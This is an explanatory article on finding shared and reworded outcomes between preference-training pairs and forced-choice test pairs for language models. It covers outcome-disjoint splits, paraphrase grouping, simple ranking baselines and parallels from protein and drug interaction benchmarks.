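# Detecting shared and reworded items between preference-training pairs and evaluation pairs

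## What can leak from preference training into a forced-choice test

Researchers who want to know what a large language model prefers usually show it two short descriptions of states of affairs and ask it to pick one. Further training on such choices can change the model's answers, and researchers check whether it has by giving the model more choices. If the test repeats material from the training, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers, a problem found throughout machine learning. Exact repeats are easy to find, but reworded ones are harder, and researchers disagree about whether some kinds of overlap are a problem at all.

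An *outcome* is a description of something that could happen, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Both examples come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), and later studies of model preferences have adopted much of its method. A *forced-choice question* shows the model two outcomes as options A and B and allows only "A" or "B" as the answer. A *preference pair* is two outcomes plus a label or probability for which one the model should prefer. A *preference edit* is fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small, specific set of examples) that aims to change which outcomes the model prefers. *Leakage* is information about the test answers that reaches the model through its training data.

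Suppose a developer wants a model to rank benefits to other people above gifts to the model, and writes four preference pairs:

| Pair | Outcome that should win | Other outcome | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A village gets a clean well | A town library opens on Sundays | 0.8 |
| 2 | A town library opens on Sundays | You receive a kayak | 0.9 |
| 3 | You receive a kayak | You receive $10 | 0.9 |
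| 4 | A footpath gets new lighting | You receive a horse | 0.9 |

The target probability could be the share of a panel that picked the first outcome. Mazeika and colleagues edited a model this way, using target probabilities from the votes of a simulated citizen assembly.

### How training on choices works

For pair 2, the developer writes a prompt with the library as option A and the kayak as option B. At the point where the answer should come, the model assigns a probability to every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Training looks at two of these, the probabilities of "A" and "B", and compares them with the target p. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

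loss = −p · log P("A") − (1 − p) · log P("B").

With p = 0.9, a model that initially gives "A" a probability of 0.3 and "B" 0.7 has a loss of about 1.12. If training raises "A" to 0.9, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.33. If "A" rises further, to 0.99, the loss goes back up to 0.47. The model therefore learns how strongly to prefer an option as well as which one to prefer. Mazeika and colleagues add a second term to the loss that penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, so that the training does not damage its other abilities.

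The loss falls just as far whether the model learns to rank libraries above kayaks, to rank other people's benefit above gifts to itself, or merely to answer "A" after this particular string of words. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) describes a simplified mathematical model of a neural network in which the answer to a comparison of items j and k is the sum (r_j − r_k) + t_jk. The first part comes from a ranking that gives every item a score r. The second is a lookup-table entry for that one pair, and it affects the answer only if the pair occurred in training. Either part can produce a right answer on a training pair, but only the ranking can produce one on a new pair. Real language models are far more complicated, but this distinction is useful when examining a test question.

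### Six forms of overlap

Each question below overlaps with the developer's four training pairs, and the overlap gets subtler going down the table.

| Form of overlap | Option A | Option B | Training pairs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | A town library opens on Sundays | You receive a kayak | 2 |
| Same pair, options swapped | You receive a kayak | A town library opens on Sundays | 2 |
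| Shared outcome in a new pair | A footpath gets new lighting | You receive a bicycle | 4 |
| Reworded outcomes | The town's library starts Sunday opening | Someone gives you a kayak | 2 |
| Answer implied by a chain | A village gets a clean well | You receive a kayak | 1 and 2 |
| Same template, another number | You receive a kayak | You receive $10,000 | 3 |

The lookup table is enough for the first row. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists duplicates that appear in both training and test data as one of eight types of leakage.

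Swapping the options changes the correct letter, so a model that has learned only the letter will fail, but one that has learned "library beats kayak" will still answer correctly without needing any wider preference. Preference researchers treat the two orders as one question. Mazeika and colleagues ask both and average the answers to cancel out a habit of picking "A", and the procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also draws the two option letters at random from the alphabet. Anyone who divides pairs into training and test sets should therefore keep both orders in the same set. Work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, found the same problem. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives the example of a test fact linking "feline" to "cat" that just reverses a training fact linking "cat" to "feline".

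*Item leakage* occurs when a new pair contains an outcome from training. The footpath, for example, occurred in training, though never against a bicycle. People who predict whether two proteins interact have a standard way to sort such cases. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes Park and Marcotte's scheme, which sorts test pairs into three classes by whether both, one or neither of their proteins appear in the training set. Outcomes can be sorted the same way. Footpath against kayak is a *both-seen* pair, footpath against bicycle is a *one-seen* pair, and a question about two outcomes that are absent from all four training pairs is *neither-seen*.

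Seeing just one of a test pair's outcomes in training can help a model choose between them. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, explain a similar mechanism for drugs and their protein targets. If a drug appears only in positive examples during training, a model can learn to predict "yes" for that drug, whatever the protein. The footpath won its only comparison in training, so a model could likewise learn to pick it over any alternative.

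The parallel is imperfect. Whether a drug acts on a protein depends on both of them, so a habit of saying "yes" to the drug is a shortcut. A ranking, however, records each outcome's tendency to win, so a model that has learned "the footpath usually wins" has learned part of what the developer wanted. But that knowledge is about the footpath, and the developer learns little from the test question about how the model ranks bicycles.

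It helps to count exact pair matches and shared items separately, as Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They used 50 pairs of tasks to choose a setting for their experiment and 150 to measure its effect. They reported that two exact pairs appeared in both sets and that 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the first set.

### Two claims that a test can support

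Whether any of this counts as leakage depends on what the developer uses the score to show. The developer may want to show only that the model now ranks the outcomes it was trained on as intended, or that the change in its preferences extends to outcomes that were not in training.

Kapoor and Narayanan's general rule is that dependence between training and test samples is leakage unless the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. In their example, a study of tissue samples had the same patients in training and test, but its claim was about new patients. The same split would have been valid for a claim about further samples from known patients. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count prior access to test material as contamination when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed capability.

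Footpath against kayak is therefore a good question for testing the narrow claim. Both outcomes appeared in training but were never paired with each other, so the answer cannot come from the lookup table. To test the broad claim, the developer needs neither-seen pairs. These require an *outcome-disjoint split*, a division of the data in which no test outcome occurs in training in any wording.

No way of splitting the pairs between training and evaluation can support a claim about how a model behaves outside the forced-choice format. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, point out that forced choices show how a model ranks outcomes, but not whether the preferred outcome motivates anything it writes elsewhere.

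### Why the last three forms are disputed

*Reworded outcomes.* Two research communities draw opposite conclusions from paraphrases. Knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts inside a model, uses them to test whether an edit generalizes. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes the three usual measures: reliability (the model gives the new answer to the trained prompt), generalizability (it also gives that answer to prompts with the same meaning) and locality (its unrelated answers stay the same). *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise treats success on paraphrased queries as evidence that an edit goes beyond surface memorization.

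In research on benchmarks, Angulo and colleagues class paraphrased and translated test items as direct contamination, along with verbatim copies, because holding out the test item would have prevented all three. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call training on such items soft contamination, and in experiments it can raise scores.

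I think the two positions are compatible once the claims are apart.

Someone who edits a fact in a model wants the edit to hold when the question is reworded. A developer making the narrow claim wants the same for one ranking, so a reworded kayak question is a fair test of that claim, and a stricter one than the original wording. It can't test the broad claim, because it still asks about the kayak from pair 2.

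A *reworded duplicate* is a training text with the same meaning as a test text but different wording. How close the two texts must be to count remains an open question. Spiesberger and colleagues use a functional definition, under which a training item is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers more than paraphrases. Applied to preferences, it would make "You receive a boat of any kind" a duplicate of the kayak outcome.

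The developer never trained the model on the well against the kayak, but pairs 1 and 2 form a chain that implies the well should win. Cheng and Lippl treat this kind of inference as the generalization worth testing, so they train on neighbours in a ranking and test on items further apart. Some knowledge-editing benchmarks test similar inferences. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model that has learned of a new British prime minister should also give a new answer about the prime minister's spouse.

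*New Embedded Representations and Evaluation Protocols for Inferring Transitive Relations* (Subramanian and Chakrabarti, 2018) uses hierarchies of types, where a program can answer many test questions by following links from one training fact to the next. Its protocol excludes all such questions from the test. It also discards test pairs with an item that never occurred in training, because the paper's method cannot represent one. A language model can read an outcome it has never seen, so a preference test can keep pairs with unseen outcomes.

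A model doesn't need to chain preferences together to answer a question that includes the top or bottom item of a ranking. As *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) notes, it can memorize that the top item wins and the bottom one loses. In the developer's chain of well, library, kayak and $10, every pair of non-neighbours contains the well or the $10. A chain needs at least five outcomes to have a pair of non-neighbours that includes neither end.

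The other is that a chain determines the answer only if the choices come from a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues fit choices with a statistical model in which each outcome has a utility, a number for how highly the language model values it, that varies randomly around a mean μ with spread σ. The probability of preferring x to y is then Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)), where Φ converts the scaled gap in utility into a probability. With equal spreads, the target of 0.8 in pair 1 corresponds to a gap of 0.84 and the 0.9 in pair 2 to a gap of 1.28. The gaps add up to 2.12, so the predicted probability of preferring the well to the kayak is 0.98. If the choices come from several orderings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues, the gaps can no longer be added this way.

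"You receive $10" and "You receive $10,000" come from the same template and are a *near miss*, two texts with almost the same wording but different meanings. *LARK* (2026), which audits mathematics problems for overlap, has a category for near misses. One example is a pair of problems with the same question about z⁴ + z² + 1 = 0 and z⁴ − z² + 1 = 0 but different answers.

When a preference question reuses a template from training, the amount of money offered determines whether the overlap raises or lowers the score. Pair 3 teaches the model to prefer the kayak to $10, which reveals the answer to a test question that offers $12 instead. If the question offers $10,000, the intended answer is presumably the money, so a model that learned "the kayak beats money" gets it wrong and scores lower. Removing every question built on a familiar template would also remove the questions that catch this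 error.

Angulo and colleagues consider a new item on an old template a validity problem that holding out items cannot solve. They propose choosing a set of changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and reporting the score with and without them. A developer can still have good reason to reuse a template, because an edit about the value of money should carry over to other sums, and it is right to test that. But the score on "You receive" questions becomes misleading when it is treated as a measure of preferences in general. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

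### Precision, recall and F1

Whatever definition of a duplicate the developer settles on, a method for finding duplicates will make two kinds of error. It will miss some, and it will flag some texts that are not duplicates. Suppose a person has gone through 200 pairings of a training outcome with a test outcome and found 20 reworded duplicates among them. An automatic method then gives these results:

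| | Duplicate | Not a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Method flags it | 15 | 10 |
| Method does not flag it | 5 | 170 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged pairings that are duplicates, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of all duplicates that the method flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A method that flags all 200 pairings has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.10 and its F1 is only 0.18.

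Accuracy would be a poor measure here because duplicates are rare. The method above is right on 185 of 200 pairings (92.5%), but a method that never flags anything would be right on 90%.

The two errors also harm the test in different ways. A leaked answer stays in the test if a method misses a reworded copy such as "Someone hands you ten dollars", which shares only the word "you" with "You receive $10". If the method instead flags "You receive $10,000" as a copy of "You receive $10", the developer loses a question that could have exposed a model for learning the wording and ignoring the amount.

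## How a random split of pairs puts test outcomes into training

Even after a developer removes every test pair that also appears in training, all the outcomes in the test may still appear in training as parts of other pairs. Developers usually make a test by holding out a random share of the pairs, perhaps 20%, and training on the rest. An outcome is absent from training only if every pair that contains it lands in the test.

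A random split is very unlikely to keep a test outcome out of training unless that outcome appears in few pairs. Suppose an outcome appears in one test pair and in d other pairs. Under an 80–20 split, the chance that all d other pairs also land in the test set is about 0.2^d, which is 1 in 3,125 for d = 5 and roughly 1 in 100 trillion for d = 20.

### The counts in a published preference edit

Mazeika and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to match the choices of a simulated citizen assembly. They took citizen profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and state, and randomly assigned each profile a Democratic or Republican affiliation. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, voted in the role of each citizen. Six citizens voted on each question, so every target probability p is a multiple of one sixth.

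Training minimised the sum of two averages:

E[ −p · log P(o₁ | q) − (1 − p) · log P(o₂ | q) ] + E[ Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ⁰(x)‖² ]

The first average is the loss from the previous section, taken over the training questions q, with o₁ and o₂ as the two answer letters. The second is taken over texts x from a general set of instructions and replies. For each text, it sums the squared distance between the edited model's activations hₗ(x) and the original model's activations hₗ⁰(x) over the network's layers l. Neither average rewards a particular ranking of outcomes outside the training questions. Any change in how the model ranks those outcomes is a by-product of the edit, and only a test on them can detect it.

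The dataset has 373 outcomes, which can form 373 × 372 / 2 = 69,378 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues sampled 12,746 questions from these pairs, trained the model on 10,196 and tested it on the other 2,550. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Wrong answers fell from about 683 to about 240, a drop too large to be due to chance.

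The 10,196 training questions each contain two of the 373 outcomes, so each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average (2 × 10,196 / 373). If the split was random, both outcomes in practically every test pair also appear in training.

Mazeika and colleagues describe an 80–20 split and do not mention holding out any outcomes. They do not say that they split the questions at random, but their counts suggest it. The training and test questions add up to all 12,746, whereas a strict outcome-disjoint split would have to leave out questions that pair a training outcome with a test outcome. The training set also has 10,196 questions, which is 80% of the total, rounded down, and a split by outcome would match that number only by coincidence.

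The overlap would be more direct if the 12,746 questions included both orders of each pair as separate questions. There would then be only 6,373 different pairs, and a random split of the questions would put the swapped version of about four in five test questions into training. The published counts are consistent with the questions including both orders or only one.

The 90.6% is good evidence that the edit taught the model how the assembly ranks these 373 outcomes. It is much weaker evidence for the broader conclusion in the paper's abstract that the edit generalizes to new scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues also found less political bias after the edit in the model's preferences over US policy proposals. This would be evidence about new outcomes if none of the proposals, in any wording, was among the 373. They don't describe the training data in enough detail to tell, and their published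 examples of outcomes from the main experiments include policies, such as a national carbon tax.

### Three baselines that use only the training answers

A small example shows how well the training answers predict the test answers. Suppose a new panel of 100 people votes on all ten pairs of five outcomes, and a random 80–20 split puts eight pairs in training and two in the test. The table gives the share of the panel that preferred the row outcome to the column outcome. The last column gives each outcome's win rate, which is the average of the training shares in its row.

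| | Well | Library | Kayak | Horse | $10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A village gets a clean well | – | test | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| A town library opens on Sundays | test | – | 0.73 | test | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.12 | 0.27 | – | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| You receive a horse | 0.05 | test | 0.27 | – | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| You receive $10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | – | 0.12 |

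In the two test pairs, the panel preferred the well to the library and the library to the horse.

*Chaining* predicts one of these test outcomes. The library beat the kayak in training and the kayak beat the horse, so the library should beat the horse. Chaining can't predict the outcome between the well and the library because neither lost a training comparison, so no chain connects them.

*Fitting one score per outcome* answers both. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome i a score s_i and sets the probability of preferring i to j at

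P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that best reproduce the training shares. Here the scores 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the well down to the $10, reproduce all eight shares. The well and the library are one point apart, so the predicted share for the well is 0.73. The library and the horse are two points apart, so the predicted share for the library is 0.88. The Thurstonian model from the previous section also predicts shares from scores, but it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

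*The training win rate* needs no fitting. This rule picks the outcome that won a larger share of its training comparisons, regardless of which outcomes it was compared with. It also gets both test questions right, since 0.94 is more than 0.84 and 0.84 is more than 0.35.

None of these methods uses the meaning of the words. The scores and win rates would be the same if the five outcomes were called V, W, X, Y and Z, and they can't be used to answer a question about anything else, such as a bicycle. An edited model that answers both test questions correctly may have learned to value benefits to other people, or it may have learned only a score for each of the five sentences.

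The second possibility requires little of a language model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model turns its internal scores for tokens into probabilities using a rule that is also a standard economic model of choice. When "A" and "B" are the only possible answers and the sampling setting is the usual one, the probability of "A" depends on the difference between the two scores through the same logistic formula as in Bradley–Terry. A model therefore only needs to store a number for each training outcome and pass the difference between the two outcomes' numbers to its output.

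These baselines would probably do well on the 373 outcomes. A fitted score for one outcome would draw on about 330 votes, from about 55 questions with six votes each, while the label of a single test question comes from only six. Elsewhere in their work, Mazeika and colleagues fit Thurstonian utilities to a model's choices and find that the utilities predict preferences on test data more accurately for larger models. One number per outcome predicts choices between new pairs of the same outcomes better when the model's choices are more coherent. A large model supplied the assembly's votes, but it played citizens with different views, and their disagreements could make the combined choices less coherent.

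A developer who reports an accuracy on both-seen pairs should therefore also report all three baselines, which take seconds to run, computed from the same training questions. Mazeika and colleagues compare their result with the unedited model's 73.2%, which shows that training had an effect but not what kind. If a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 10,196 training questions also scored about 90%, the test result would give no reason to think the edit had done more than store 373 scores.

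The fitted score is the most important of the three, particularly when the pairs are not a random sample. To estimate utilities efficiently, Mazeika and colleagues start with the same number of random comparisons for every outcome, then favour pairs whose estimated utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far. An outcome compared mostly with others of similar utility wins about half the time wherever it ranks, so its win rate is a poor guide to its utility. A fitted score accounts for the utilities of the outcomes it was compared with.

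If the assembly's choices follow a single ranking, the fitted score's accuracy will already be close to the highest that the noisy labels permit, and the edited model may be unable to beat it by much. The developer then cannot use pairs whose outcomes both appeared in training to distinguish a general preference from a list of scores, and needs pairs with new outcomes.

### What happened when biologists separated the pairs

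Biologists encountered the same problem more than a decade ago in programs that predict protein interactions. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, devised the both-seen, one-seen and neither-seen classes that the previous section applied to outcomes. When they split yeast and human data at random, more than 99% of the test pairs were both-seen. They estimated that among all 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% were both-seen, while 49.2% were one-seen and 31.6% were neither-seen, so with a random split the programs were tested almost entirely on the smallest class.

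The mismatch is larger for preferences than for proteins. Humans have a limited number of proteins, but someone could describe an unlimited number of outcomes, so in almost every pair that a deployed model could be given, neither outcome appeared in training.

Park and Marcotte tested seven programs and found significant differences between the classes for all of them. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (Ding, Tang and Guo, 2016) lists the scores as AUCs. The AUC is the probability that a program rates a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting one, so random guessing scores 0.5. One of the better programs scored 0.82 on both-seen yeast pairs, 0.61 on one-seen pairs and 0.58 on neither-seen pairs. It also scored 0.82 under an ordinary random split. *SPRINT* later compared five programs on the same data and found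 the same decline from class to class.

A newer method scored higher in every class, but its drop was just as large. The deep-learning program in *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* reached 94.5% accuracy on both-seen pairs, 78.5% on one-seen pairs and 72.7% on neither-seen pairs. The last figure overstates how well the program did. The published rates of correct answers imply that about 71% of the neither-seen pairs were interacting, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored nearly as well. The AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell from 0.98 to 0.88 to 0.71 across the three classes.

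Dietrich (2026), in *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, trained and tested the same kind of network on 76,306 drug pairs, changing only how the pairs were split. A random split of the pairs gave 61,044 for training and 15,262 for testing. For the other split, Dietrich picked a random 20% of the drugs and moved every pair containing one of them to the test set, which left 49,780 pairs for training and 26,526 for testing. The AUC was 0.863 when the pairs were split at random and 0.639 when they were split by drug.

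The second test contained no both-seen pairs, but most of its pairs were one-seen. If drugs appeared in pairs equally often, only about one test pair in nine would consist of two new drugs, so the score for neither-seen pairs alone could be even lower. However, the network also had 18% fewer pairs to learn from under the second split, which may have lowered the score, so Dietrich calls that result conservative. Training both versions on the same number of pairs would show how much of such a drop comes from the new items.

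The reason for these drops carries over to preferences, because any system that learns from pairs can also learn about their members separately. The size of the drops probably does not carry over. Most of these programs learn about a protein or a drug from a limited set of examples, while a language model has already learned about kayaks and libraries long before the edit. The model edited by Mazeika and colleagues agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of questions before the edit, so it also starts above chance on new outcomes.

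### Balancing the test, and why it suits preferences badly

Park and Marcotte traced part of the gap to proteins that appeared more often in one kind of training pair, interacting or non-interacting, than in the other. They built new versions of the data to suppress learning from this imbalance. On the new yeast data, the program that had scored 0.82 on both-seen pairs scored 0.64, according to Ding and colleagues. Its neither-seen score barely changed.

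| Yeast data | Both-seen | One-seen | Neither-seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Imbalance suppressed | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Most of this program's advantage on both-seen pairs had come from knowing how often each protein interacts with others.

For each drug or protein v, Ahmadian and colleagues computed r_v, the share of its recorded pairs that are positive, meaning that the two members interact. They then built baselines that use only these shares. The simplest gives a pair the r_v of one member and ignores the other. On a standard set of drugs and protein targets, such baselines performed about as well as MIDTI, a leading deep-learning model. They also did well on precision–recall curves and on lists of the top predictions, so changing the performance measure did not expose the problem.

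The test that did expose it has about as many positive as negative pairs for every single drug and protein. Ahmadian and colleagues measure the balance of each one with the entropy

H_v = −r_v · log₂ r_v − (1 − r_v) · log₂(1 − r_v),

which is 1 when half of its pairs are positive and 0 when all its pairs have the same label. Their program starts with all the positive pairs and adds negative ones, favouring those whose members still have too few negatives. It then adds or removes one positive and one negative pair at a time, searching for a test set that is both balanced and large. On these tests the baselines fell close to guessing, and MIDTI's score dropped sharply towards theirs.

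The drop was smaller for predictions of how pairs of drugs act together on cancer cells. The drug-pair dataset was more balanced to begin with, and its negative pairs came from experiments. The drug–target data had no recorded negatives, so Ahmadian and colleagues had to treat every unrecorded pair as negative.

The one-member baseline has a counterpart for preferences, which applies to one-seen pairs. Suppose that all outcomes follow a strict ranking, that pairs form at random, and that a model has learned the rank of only one outcome in each pair. If that outcome ranks above a share u of all others, the most accurate rule is to pick it when u is more than one half and reject it otherwise. This rule is right with probability u or 1 − u, whichever is larger, which averages 75% over all ranks. One-seen scores should therefore be reported with this baseline, since a model can reach it with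 no information about the other outcome.

Balancing itself works less well here. If the labels of the test pairs follow a single ranking, the highest-ranked outcome always wins and the lowest-ranked always loses, so no choice of pairs can make either win half the time. A developer could instead test only pairs whose outcomes had similar win rates in training, which would reduce the win-rate baseline to guessing. But most of those pairs would be close contests, where a small panel gives unreliable labels. If 60% of citizens prefer one outcome, a panel of six random citizens will produce a majority for the other 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time.

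Cheng and Lippl avoid part of this problem by balancing the training pairs. If training covers only neighbours in a ranking, every outcome except the top and bottom ones wins once and loses once. Win rates then can't be used to order the outcomes in the middle, and the test can use pairs that are far apart in the ranking and have clear answers. But chaining and fitted scores still work, because both use the links between pairs. Ruling them out requires keeping the test outcomes out of training.

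### The price of an outcome-disjoint split

An outcome-disjoint split divides the points first and lets the lines follow. Suppose the developer holds out 75 of the 373 outcomes, about 20%, and samples the same share of possible pairs as Mazeika and colleagues, 12,746 out of 69,378 or 18.4%. The questions then divide as follows:

| Class | Possible pairs | Sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes held out (neither-seen) | 75 × 74 / 2 = 2,775 | about 510 |
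| One outcome held out (one-seen) | 75 × 298 = 22,350 | about 4,106 |
| No outcome held out (training) | 298 × 297 / 2 = 44,253 | about 8,130 |

Compared with the random split, training has a fifth fewer questions, and the strict test has 510 instead of 2,550. Nearly a third of all questions are one-seen and belong in neither set. They are still useful, because Park and Marcotte recommend a separate score for each class. The developer can get all three scores from a single edited model by also setting aside several hundred of the 8,130 pairs as a both-seen test.

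Holding out more outcomes makes the strict test larger but leaves far fewer pairs for training. If the developer holds out a share h of the outcomes, about h² of the pairs are neither-seen and about (1 − h)² remain for training. To get 2,550 neither-seen questions at the same sampling rate, the developer would have to hold out 167 outcomes, which would leave only about 3,880 training pairs.

A smaller test gives a less certain score. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent questions is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90.6% accuracy, this is 0.58 percentage points for 2,550 questions and 1.29 points for 510.

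Even a standard error of 1.29 points is too low, because the questions are not independent. Each held-out outcome appears in about 14 of the 510 questions, and a model that assigns the wrong value to one outcome may get many of those 14 wrong. Each question shares an outcome with about 25 others, so the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 25r, where r is the correlation between right answers on two questions that share an outcome. A correlation of just 0.05 raises the standard error from 1.29 to about 1.9 points.

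The number of held-out outcomes limits the precision, however many questions the developer asks about them. If the developer asked all 2,775 possible questions about the 75 outcomes, the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.55 points. But each question would share an outcome with 146 others, so the true standard error would be about 1.6 points if the correlation stayed the same.

Resampling by outcome takes this into account without any guess about the correlation. The developer draws 75 outcomes at random from the 75 held-out ones, putting each back after it is drawn, so that some come up twice or more and others not at all. If outcome i came up w_i times, the pair of i and j gets the weight w_i · w_j, and the accuracy for that draw is

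Σ w_i · w_j · c_ij / Σ w_i · w_j,

where the sums run over the test pairs and c_ij is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After a few thousand draws, the standard deviation of these accuracies estimates the standard error. Resampling individual questions would treat 14 questions about one outcome as 14 separate pieces of evidence. To measure the gain from the edit, the developer should calculate the edited model's accuracy minus the unedited model's within each draw, since both models answer the same questions.

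The developer can get more strict test questions by dividing the outcomes into five groups and running the edit five times, holding out a different group each time. Every outcome is then held out once, and the five strict tests together contain about 2,520 questions. This takes five rounds of fine-tuning, which is practical for a small model, and the combined result measures the editing method more than any one edited model.

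The developer can also keep all 373 outcomes for training and write new ones for the test. A simulated assembly can vote on the new outcomes cheaply, while a panel of people would be expensive. The new outcomes may differ from the old ones in topic or difficulty, so the unedited model should answer the same questions as a baseline.

When a formula generates the outcomes, new ones are easy to produce. Buchanan and Foster describe investments only by their expected return and the standard deviation of that return. They fine-tuned a Llama model towards chosen levels of risk aversion and tested it on menus held out of training. A correct answer on a new menu can come from a rule the model has learned for the two numbers, which is the preference Buchanan and Foster wanted to install, but it can't come from a stored score for a familiar sentence. Such a test would be weaker if a held-out option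 differed from a training option by only a fraction of a percentage point.

### Grouping reworded duplicates before the split

A split can leak even when no outcome appears word for word in both training and test pairs. If "You receive a kayak" is in training and "Someone gives you a kayak" is held out, the model can apply its score for the first sentence to the second. Ahmadian and colleagues raise the same concern about proteins. A model can use known proteins with similar sequences to estimate how often a new protein interacts, so held-out proteins also need to be checked for similarity to those in training.

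To prevent this, the developer groups similar outcomes first, then assigns each whole group to either training or the test. The developer draws a second set of lines between the points, this time joining outcomes that count as duplicates (the next section compares ways to find them). Points connected by these lines, directly or through other points, form one group, called a connected component. Resampling also uses whole groups instead of single outcomes.

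*Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) measured how much such grouping helps. The study drew five samples of about 50,000 protein interactions, split each one 90–10 in several ways, and counted the test interactions that had a near-duplicate in training, judged by the three-dimensional shape of the region where the proteins touch. When the split only kept identical database entries for an interaction from appearing in both training and test, 86% of the test interactions had a near-duplicate. Splitting by the source record lowered this to 65%. Grouping proteins that shared at least 30% of their sequence, and assigning each group whole to training or test, lowered it to 30%.

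The remaining 30% came from comparing the wrong feature, since two proteins can have quite different sequences and still form almost identical contact regions. Outcomes can likewise have the same meaning but share almost no words, so grouping them by wording would separate them.

The protein method also joined proteins that interact with each other, so that no pair straddled training and test, and this still left about 5,600 groups. Copying that step for preferences would be a mistake. Each of the 373 outcomes appears in 68 comparisons on average, so joining every two outcomes that were ever compared would almost certainly put all 373 into one group, which could not be split. A developer should join outcomes only when they are similar, and accept that pairs which straddle the split become one-seen.

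Similarity alone can also produce one huge group. A connected component needs a chain of similar items, but its two ends need not resemble each other. If a rule joins sums of money that differ by up to 25%, it connects "You receive $10" to "You receive $12", and that to "You receive $15". If the data contains enough sums in between, 31 such steps reach $10,000, the near miss from the previous section.

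Some preference studies use outcomes similar enough for this to happen. Zhou and Ackerman built pools of 1,548 animal, 1,492 country and 260 religion outcomes, in which different numbers of the same kinds of entity are saved. A loose rule could link saving 100 dogs to saving 120 dogs and to saving 100 wolves, and so merge most of the animal pool into one group. Assigning groups at random would then put almost all the animal outcomes on the same side of the split.

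A stricter threshold breaks the chains but lets more duplicates through. The developer can instead require every member of a group to resemble every other member, which keeps $10 and $10,000 apart. This still puts some close neighbours, such as $100 and $120, in different groups, so the developer should drop the outcomes along any border between training and test. When a whole pool follows one template, it may be better to treat it as a single group and hold out an entire kind of outcome, such as all the animals. This tests a broader claim, and the score will probably be lower.

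People can group a few hundred outcomes by hand. Sorting 373 short sentences by topic is much less work than comparing all 69,378 pairs of sentences. Experts had sorted the interactions in SKEMPI v2.0, a standard protein dataset, into types such as antibody–antigen, but many later users split the data by database code. *Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* found near-duplicates in training for 56% of the test interactions in one such split, and for none in a split that followed the experts' types.

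### When shared outcomes are legitimate

Some developers need only the narrow claim from the previous section, that a model ranks a fixed list of outcomes as intended. For example, a city might want a model to rank 373 proposed projects as a citizen panel would, without asking the panel about all 69,378 pairs. Test pairs that share outcomes with training are the right ones here, because holding out projects would measure how well the model ranks unseen projects, which the city doesn't need. Park and Marcotte write that if both-seen pairs are the only ones of interest, a random split "may be just fine", provided that the report notes the limitation.

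Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of positive pairs can reflect a real property, such as a protein's tendency to bind to many drugs, so they recommend using balanced tests alongside ordinary ones. This reason for keeping ordinary tests applies more strongly to preferences, because the city wanted the model to learn each project's tendency to win.

On this reading, the result of Mazeika and colleagues is useful. They trained on about 15% of the possible pairs, and the edited model matched the assembly on 90.6% of the test pairs. If those test pairs are typical, the model should do about as well on the tens of thousands of pairs that nobody put to the assembly. The baselines still matter in practice, because a city that finds a table of 373 fitted scores equally accurate can use the table and skip the fine-tuning.

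The claim should also be limited to the way the questions were asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices within tasks such as writing a news article or a school essay. The implied exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A both-seen score from a bare forced-choice prompt may therefore not hold in other settings, even for the listed outcomes.

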